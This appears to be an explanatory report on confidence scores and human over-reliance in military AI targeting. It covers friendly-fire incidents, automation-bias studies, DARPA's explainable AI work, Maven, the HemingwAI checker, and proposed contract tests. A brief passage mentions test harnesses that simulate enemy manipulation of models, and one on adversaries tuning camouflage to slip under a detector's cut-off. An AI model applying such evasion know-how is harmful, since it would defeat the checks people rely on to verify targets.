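On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft by radio for a friendly identification signal and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

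The British board of inquiry found that the classification rules covered missiles from around the world instead of the specific threat from Iraq. It also found that training taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

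Real missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition sorties. Even a very low error rate could therefore result in a friendly aircraft being classified as a missile.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also used. Crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded a climbing aircraft sending a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight. The ship fired on the Iran Air flight about seven minutes after it took off.

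The Navy's investigation found that Aegis's data on the airliner were correct and that members of the crew misread or misreported them. It pointed to stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive readings on a small display to see that the aircraft was climbing. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected that output. But the captain never had a clear machine judgement of "airliner" to reject, so the incident is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

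Telling crews to trust their systems less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner. Both crews needed to know which part of the display was reliable, how common each kind of aircraft was, and what evidence would contradict their expectation of a threat.

### Why surveys and operations may differ

The Army artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" was sceptical at first. Experience may have changed his mind. If a system is right 95% of the time, an operator has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in 20 recommendations, and someone who accepts everything will usually be right. In the West Point experiment, about half the advice was wrong and each person made only ten timed decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy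 varies. The experiment may therefore not have given participants a chance to become over-reliant.

Participants in the West Point experiment also had to answer before seeing the advice, a step that civilian experiments have found reduces over-reliance. A targeter who sees a ready-made nomination has no earlier answer of their own to defend. Nor could the experiment test errors of omission, such as failing to search an area because the software raised no alert.

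Operations are also much faster over long periods. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the attack, or one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the approvals equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Staff had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand, so this does not measure how long they spent checking. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

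Aversion to AI also depends on knowing that AI was involved. The American and Israeli experiments labelled the source, but reports to senior Israeli leaders did not, according to the investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, so a commander wary of the software would have had no reason to treat those reports with more caution.

Officers' stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how they will act under such conditions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical systems with varying features. Officers expressed more trust in systems that were precise, had non-lethal uses, and operated under some human control and international oversight. But the survey measured only attitudes, and an officer with all these preferences could still approve a bad nomination at the end of a 12-hour shift.

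Real operations could also make people more careful than a survey does, since a mistake may kill someone. The reports of over-reliance, which include one targeter's account and anonymous comments about some CENTCOM staff, come mostly from individuals whose experience may be unusual. Neither these reports of real conditions nor the experiments, which measure rates under artificial conditions, show how often operators approve a wrong recommendation in war.

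### What training can and cannot repair

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their results give some reason to doubt that exposure to AI helped, because people with more AI knowledge and experience were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether they were cadets or civilians. The cadets' advantage could have come from military training, motivation or the kind of person who attends West Point.

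A little knowledge may even make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern in the 9,000-person survey to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. A one-hour introduction to Maven might teach soldiers to use the software before they have learned when to doubt it. Training programmes should therefore measure soldiers' decisions before and after the course, because asking whether they feel more comfortable with AI would not reveal overconfidence.

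Calibration is hard to teach. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier work in which telling people only whether each answer was right did not improve their calibration. Successful courses have mostly combined expert instruction with personal feedback, and often need at least 100 judgements from each person to estimate that person's errors. Such training is feasible for full-time targeting staff but much harder to provide to all 100,000 Maven users.

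The artificial tasks suggest that trainees could practise by judging images on their own, to learn their own accuracy, and then studying the detector's record in the same conditions. A trainee who judges 85% of covered vehicles correctly should generally defer to a detector that judges 95% correctly, but not to one that judges 70% correctly. When one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, the trainee also has to apply the right threshold for action.

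Testers can plant wrong nominations in exercises to check whether the lesson has worked. If operators approve ten of 100 wrong nominations, their true rate of missed errors is probably between 5% and 18%. The exercise also needs sound nominations that look doubtful at first, or operators could score well by rejecting everything. Errors should be rare, as they would be with a good system, so that operators have time to become complacent. If one nomination in 20 is wrong, a test with 100 errors takes 2,000 nominations, which a unit would have to spread across several operators and exercises.

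Training can supply the practice with false alarms that Patriot crews needed. It can also teach staff to ask how old an image is or whether two reports share a source. But training cannot help an analyst see a warning stored in a database that the targeting software does not search, or work out a detector's accuracy over snow if nobody has measured it.

Training also cannot correct an error rate that commanders have chosen to accept, as Israeli commanders reportedly did with Lavender, where some reviews lasted only seconds. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures may also call for personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If a unit has time to check 50 nominations a day and its commander demands 200, better training will mostly make operators more aware that they are skipping checks, because it won't give them time to do the rest.

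## What vendors and governments have built, required and tested

Operators cannot measure for themselves how accurate a detector is over snow, so they depend on the company that built it and the officials who bought and tested it. American and British defence agencies have paid for research on conveying the limits of AI systems since at least 2017, but most of it produced only prototypes, papers and tools for developers. Maven did reach operators, and the public figures on its performance cover speed, staff numbers and targets.

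### The DARPA explainable AI programme

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA ran the Explainable AI (XAI) programme to help users understand AI systems and judge when to trust them. Its manager, David Gunning, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that an opaque system may be fine for many commercial uses, but some military and medical users need to know exactly how the system approached a decision.

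Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that eleven teams from universities and companies built systems that could explain their outputs. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as independent evaluator. Researchers planned to compare four groups of users: those given full explanations, partial explanations or no explanations, and those using a conventional system. They would measure whether users could predict what the system would do, did the task better, and knew when to rely on it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) notes that nobody can neatly separate the performance of such a system from that of its user.

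One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, tested its explanations with the video game StarCraft II. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that players defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the rounds to give players a reason to learn its limits. For example, it might stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

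After studying the explanations, players scored higher and were better at choosing when to use the AI. Some lured enemies out of the area that triggered the failure. The team found no significant improvement without explanations. But the players were experienced gamers who had a guided tutorial. The screen also combined a plot of the AI's predicted performance with explanations of its actions, so the result does not show how much the confidence display contributed.

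The value of explanations is less clear elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but showing them explanations did not help significantly more than showing them the AI's confidence scores. A military buyer could reasonably try a calibrated score first, since it is cheaper to build and quicker to read.

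Druce and colleagues also found an AI that could not be usefully explained. It played the arcade game Amidar well and seemed to dodge its enemies. When the researchers removed the enemies, which should have made the game easier, its score collapsed. The AI had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so its moves had no general reason that an explanation could convey. A military buyer could easily run a similar test on a vehicle detector by changing one feature of a scene and watching the output.

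The programme produced a set of software tools called XAITK. According to Kitware, a company that develops it, the toolkit moved into a Pentagon programme for computer vision. It mainly suits developers and testers, who can use it to find a detector that relies on the background of an image and fix the fault before the detector reaches operators.

### The US-UK research alliance

The DAIS alliance brought together the British and American defence laboratories, IBM, Cardiff University and the University of California, Los Angeles. Its researchers were interested in coalitions that form quickly, where an analyst may have to use a partner's AI service without first learning how to use it. Tomsett and colleagues argue that such a service should show both why it gave an answer and how uncertain the answer is.

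Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to tell two types of enemy vehicle apart by their camouflage. If an explanation highlights the paint, an analyst who knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on both types will doubt the label. But if a vehicle arrives in a new pattern, an explanation alone could mislead the analyst, because the image is unlike anything in the training data and the network's reasons for its label may be meaningless. The analyst also needs a warning that the model's training has not prepared it for this image. They call this epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, unlike aleatoric uncertainty.

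The researchers admit that the scenario is somewhat contrived, and they did not test it on analysts. DAIS lists the work's products as six user roles, six scenarios showing how people in those roles would use an AI system, and high-level design requirements. By its own account, other researchers embraced the ideas. The alliance measured which kinds of explanation people preferred, but the list includes no fielded system and no measurement of military decisions. The work's lasting use is probably as a specification that a buyer could borrow.

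### How soldiers and companies developed Maven

Companies developed Maven by changing the software while soldiers used early versions in exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps and its commercial partners did this through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A Pentagon official quoted in MilitarySpot's *Developing Cutting Edge Tech With Frontline Innovators* concluded that operational problems should drive what the military builds.

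The best-known result is an increase in speed. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, says that passing targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes less than a minute. These times don't show how often the data were right.

Users are much less likely to notice inaccurate confidence scores than a slow page or a missing button. If detections marked 90% are right only 78% of the time, no single case reveals it. Exercise organisers could have measured this because they know where their own vehicles are and can compare every score with the truth, at least for those vehicles and that terrain. The public accounts of Scarlet Dragon describe feedback from soldiers but don't report such a comparison.

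Several organisations contribute to what the operator sees. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the Maven programme, which includes target recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform that draws on those models and many other feeds. Palantir is the platform's main software integrator. If another supplier's detector produces a score, the integrator may have to display that score without ever having measured its calibration.

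Soldiers also build parts of the system themselves. NATO has its own version of Maven, run by a task force under Colonel Arnel David. He told an AFCEA event that Palantir's engineers provide the software and system models, while military users build new applications on top. There were then fewer than 50 such applications, and he expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year. This lets a headquarters solve its own problems without waiting for a contractor. But a staff officer can also build a target list that omits the confidence score, and the company that calibrated the detector would not know.

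An Army official told DefenseScoop that use of systems such as Maven had spread from corps headquarters down to platoons in some cases. Unlike a corps, a platoon of a few dozen soldiers usually has no analysts who can question a detection, so the screen has to show more of the context.

#### The contracts

In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (C4ISRNET). A year later it raised the most it could spend under the contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion (Newsmax). According to CSIS, Smart System work was added to that contract in autumn 2025, so the total is not the price of the Smart System alone.

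Feinberg's March 2026 letter moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office and gave future contracting to the Army. An agency that has supervised a system for years knows where it fails, and much of that knowledge may be held in test records or by particular people. The Army needs those records, including the bad results, to write the next contract, but public reports of the transfer do not mention them.

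### HemingwAI

HemingwAI, developed by the American government contractor ASRC Federal, checks text from language models and gives users a score and the evidence behind it. The company has published more about both than Palantir has about Maven. The following description is the vendor's own, from *HemingwAI* by Adams and Banerjee (2026), who work for ASRC Federal.

The tool splits a model's answer into separate claims and searches a set of reference documents for passages on each one. It then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The user sees the answer with the claims highlighted and can click through to the source page. The confidence score is the share of claims that the tool could verify, so an answer with 18 verified claims out of 22 gets 81.8%.

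That number is not the probability that the answer is right. An answer with 22 claims, one of them a wrong grid reference, would score 95.5%, even if the grid reference were the only part that mattered. The score also treats contradicted and unverifiable claims alike, though the detailed display separates them. The checker can also make mistakes. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 22 are right is 32%.

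Even a perfect checker would only compare the answer with the source documents. Adams and Banerjee acknowledge that a model can faithfully repeat an inaccurate source. A statement that the school in Minab was a military site would have matched the official target database, so a tool using that database as its reference could have ticked the statement as supported. The display would need to show the source's date next to the tick.

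#### What the company tested

ASRC Federal tested HemingwAI on a public benchmark of about 15,000 question-and-answer pairs, in random batches of 100. It reports that the tool was 11% to 21% better at telling true answers from false ones than Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, working alone. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so a single batch is weak evidence, but the company found a gain in every batch. The comparison may also overstate the tool's advantage, because HemingwAI could search the benchmark's reference passages, while the company mentions only the questions and answers when describing the baseline.

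The company's own experts then tried the tool on published Army manuals of several hundred pages each. In one demonstration, the language model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI flagged the contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". After the experts complained that an earlier version cited whole manuals, the developers added links to the exact page. If the documents don't cover a question, the tool declines to answer and gives the reason.

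Adams and Banerjee conclude that HemingwAI can reduce analysts' review time and that its output aligned strongly with human judgement. They give no figures for either claim. They also do not report how often answers scored at 80% or 100% were correct, or any use by a military unit. The page links look useful even if the score is unreliable, because they let a staff officer check a claim in seconds. The score needs an independent test before anyone compares it with a threshold.

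### What the vendor knows and what the government knows

A vendor knows how it trained and changed its model, and the government knows the conditions in which the model is used. Neither knows enough alone to work out what a score of 90% means on a particular stretch of the front line.

Classified use widens the gap. Suppose a system makes 10,000 nominations in a month and 1,000 are wrong. Staff notice 300 of the errors and write up 60, and security officers release six of the reports to the vendor. From six errors in 10,000, the vendor would conclude that its product is wrong 0.06% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. The six reports will also be unrepresentative, because the officers released the ones that revealed least about operations. A vendor that doesn't know how many nominations the system made cannot calculate a rate.

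HemingwAI can run on an isolated network, which protects the data but also keeps the company from seeing the tool's mistakes. Adams and Banerjee plan to let users rate claims with a thumbs up or down and to use those ratings to improve the tool. Someone will have to decide whether ratings made on a secret network may leave it.

One answer is to send engineers with security clearances to work inside the classified network. They can examine the failures directly, but a small company may have few cleared engineers, and they may not be able to tell colleagues what they saw. Another is for the government to release only totals, such as "400 detections scored near 90%, 312 correct". Only 78% of those detections were correct, so the vendor can tell that the system is overconfident without seeing any images, but it can't tell why.

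The government can also correct the scores itself, without seeing inside the model, if the vendor provides the score for every label instead of only the highest. Raising each score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 100% is equivalent to temperature scaling, which divides the logits by T. With T = 2, a tester takes the square root of each score and rescales, so the earlier image's scores of 92% for launcher, 6% for lorry and 2% for bus become 71%, 18% and 11%. A tester on a classified network can choose T using recent labelled images without showing them to the vendor.

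| What a score needs | Who holds it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every label | Vendor | Testers can correct the calibration themselves |
| Test results by terrain, sensor and target type | Vendor | They show where the score applies |
| Notice of every model change | Vendor | An old calibration may no longer hold |
| Share of real targets among objects in the area | Government | Rare targets make more of the alerts false |
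| Sensor changes and processing settings | Government | A new camera can change the scores |
| Checked results, including errors, by score | Government | They reveal overconfidence |
| Relative harm of a wrong strike and a missed target | Government | It sets the threshold for acting |

A vendor has reason to withhold test results by terrain, because they would show rivals and customers where its product is weak. The government may not want to give a contractor its estimate of the proportion of real targets, because that estimate is intelligence. The exchange can still take place if both parties give their information to a government test team.

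### Rules and guidance

The most cited American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon still referred to the directive's January 2023 edition.

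The directive covers some decision support functions, although critics argue that it covers none because it governs weapon systems and a program that recommends targets on a map is not one. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them or rank them, so the rules on testing and controls apply when those functions are built into a missile launcher. It is much less clear that the rules apply to separate software that performs the same functions and passes a nomination to the launcher's crew, although the crew depends on it just as heavily. Maven can send a fire order straight to the Army's artillery system, so one could argue that the two together form a weapon system.

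Winning that argument would have limited effect. The directive reserves its special review by senior officials for autonomous weapons and generally exempts semi-autonomous ones, and it has no standard for confidence scores. In Minab, the missiles flew to coordinates that officers had set, and rules about missile autonomy would not have led anyone to recheck an old database entry.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration explicitly mentions decision support. Endorsing states say they should test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and train personnel to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides what counts as enough testing or training.

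British policy comes closest to addressing confidence and context. The "understanding" principle in the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, Ambitious, Safe, Responsible, requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. JSP 936, a directive issued in November 2024, turned the policy's principles into instructions for defence staff. A British project team therefore has to plan for how users will understand an output, but the principle sets no threshold for "appropriately", which is a matter of judgement.

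#### Testing guidance and the 2026 request

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test early, because problems found late lead to costly rework. The guidebook is advisory, so a programme manager with a deadline can do less than it suggests.

There is political pressure to move quickly. When the Pentagon published a new AI strategy in January 2026, Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. That same week the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose label was out of date in the Minab case, asked companies for better ways to test and validate AI (DefenseScoop). Speed and better testing are compatible if automated tests replace slow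 ones, but not if officials treat testing itself as a barrier.

The most promising step is MYSTIC DEPOT, a request for proposals that the Defense Innovation Unit and ODNI issued in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes a common test system for any vendor's AI that could run on unclassified and classified networks. It would simulate poor communications and enemy attempts to manipulate the model. Experts would also test whether people and AI working together do better than "either humans or AI alone", a requirement in the announcement quoted in Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

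This standard is demanding, and it is the right one for decision support because it would detect a display that makes good operators perform worse. Neither account of the request mentions checking confidence scores, though a team test would reveal some of the harm from bad scores. The request is for a tool and does not require anyone to test systems already in use.

DARPA has begun a longer-term effort with a research roadmap on problems in AI security and reliability (DARPA, 2026). It draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA plans to update the roadmap every six months. The roadmap doesn't oblige anyone to build anything, but the workshop brought together people who know the models with people who know the missions.

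#### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. One reason Anthropic gave was that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. It did not object in the same way to decision support, in which a person approves each strike. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which created difficulties for Maven because the system used Claude.

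A complete win for either side would not have settled how Maven should display doubt about an answer from Claude. The dispute does affect confidence scores in one practical way. Testers have to start again if the military switches models, because the old model's accuracy record does not carry over to the new one.

### A sample contract requirement

In an announcement about a contest for software to direct autonomous vehicles, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) quotes a promise that the human decision-maker will always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A contract can turn such a promise into a testable requirement. The following invented example is for software that nominates targets to a strike cell, and a supplier has to meet it separately in each set of conditions that the contract lists.

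| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each nomination arrives with its score, main alternative, source age and a note on whether the conditions were tested | Check 150 nominations as they appear in the final briefing | No field missing from any of them |
| Scores match results | Check 385 independent nominations scored at 90% | Between 87% and 93% are correct |
| The system flags unfamiliar cases | Run 200 unfamiliar and 200 familiar cases, all chosen by the government | At least 180 unfamiliar cases flagged, and at most ten familiar ones |
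| Operators decide better with the system | Compare operators alone, the AI alone and both together on 1,000 nominations | The team does less harm than either, by more than the margin of error |

The first test checks the briefing instead of the detector's output because fields are lost between the two. It needs only a short version of the context record. If all 150 nominations in a sample are complete, the sample-size rule given earlier gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of nominations lack a field.

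The second pass mark is less strict than it appears, because a system with a small error can often pass. A system whose 90% scores are right 90% of the time would pass about 95 of 100 such tests. If those scores were right only 87% of the time, it would still pass about half the tests, and at 84% it would pass about one in 20.

The third may be too ambitious. The simpler detector in the energy-score experiment missed a third of the unfamiliar pictures, and those were easier to detect than a well-made decoy would be. If no product can pass, the buyer should openly lower the pass mark and send more cases to analysts.

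#### Scoring the team test

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 nominations are valid and 100 are wrong, and the commander judges a wrong strike ten times as harmful as a missed target. Two displays, A and B, go through the test.

| Who decides | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets rejected | Total errors | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 30 | 150 | 180 | 450 |
| AI alone, with a fixed cut-off | 40 | 90 | 130 | 490 |
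| Operators with display A | 20 | 120 | 140 | 320 |
| Operators with display B | 45 | 20 | 65 | 470 |

Operators make by far the fewest errors with display B, so it would score best on a test that counted only accuracy. But they approve more wrong targets with it than when working alone, and so do more harm. With display A, operators are slightly less accurate than the AI but do the least harm.

Display A only just passes, because it saves 130 units compared with operators alone and the margin of error is about 123 if the cases are independent. With half as many nominations and the same error rates, the display would fail, because the saving would be 65 units and the margin about 87. Differences in skill between operators also widen the margin, so testers need many operators in each group and should assign them at random.

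The result depends on the harm ratio. If a wrong strike were only twice as harmful as a missed target, display B would do much better, with 110 units of harm to display A's 160. The government has to set the ratio before the test, because a vendor cannot be expected to meet a standard that has not been chosen, and a government that chooses the ratio after seeing the results can make almost any product pass.

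#### Who runs the test, and how often

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks that a system meets its contract, from operational testing, in which representative personnel use it in its planned environment. The first three requirements suit developmental testing. The fourth needs real operators working at the pace they would face in a campaign, rather than the gamers and vendor's own experts who supplied the evidence for two of the projects described above.

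The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to run such tests itself instead of leaving them to vendors. The government should at least choose the test cases and keep them secret, so that vendors can't tune their models to them. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut of about half the staff at the office that oversees operational testing.

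At ten minutes per nomination, the full team test takes the two groups of operators in the example about 333 hours, so a unit cannot repeat it whenever a supplier updates its model. Once people have labelled the cases, software can rerun most of the first three tests on every update. The unit can then keep the full team test for changes to the display or large changes in the scores. A product that passes the tests for desert but fails them for forest can still be useful. The contract can require it to show "accuracy not measured" instead of a score over forest until it passes there.

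### What remains secret

Public demonstrations of Maven show yellow boxes around possible targets and the steps for nominating one. Public descriptions do not establish whether a box comes with a confidence score, whether anyone has calibrated that score, or whether the operator can see the image's age and the next most likely label. They also omit the cut-off at which a box appears and who may change it. Palantir's statement that people remain responsible for approving targets does not cover what the software shows them. Even CSIS drew partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

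Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who learned that a detector fails under pine trees would park vehicles there, and one who knew its cut-off could design camouflage to score just below it. The test images and the accuracy figures by terrain and target type should stay classified.

The same reasoning doesn't cover whether Maven displays a probability, whether an independent team has checked it, or whether the contract has a pass mark, because knowing these things would help an enemy very little. The Pentagon could publish those three facts and show the test results to members of Congress and inspectors with clearances. If Maven shows no score, soldiers already know that from the screen, but disclosure would let the legislators who fund it ask why.
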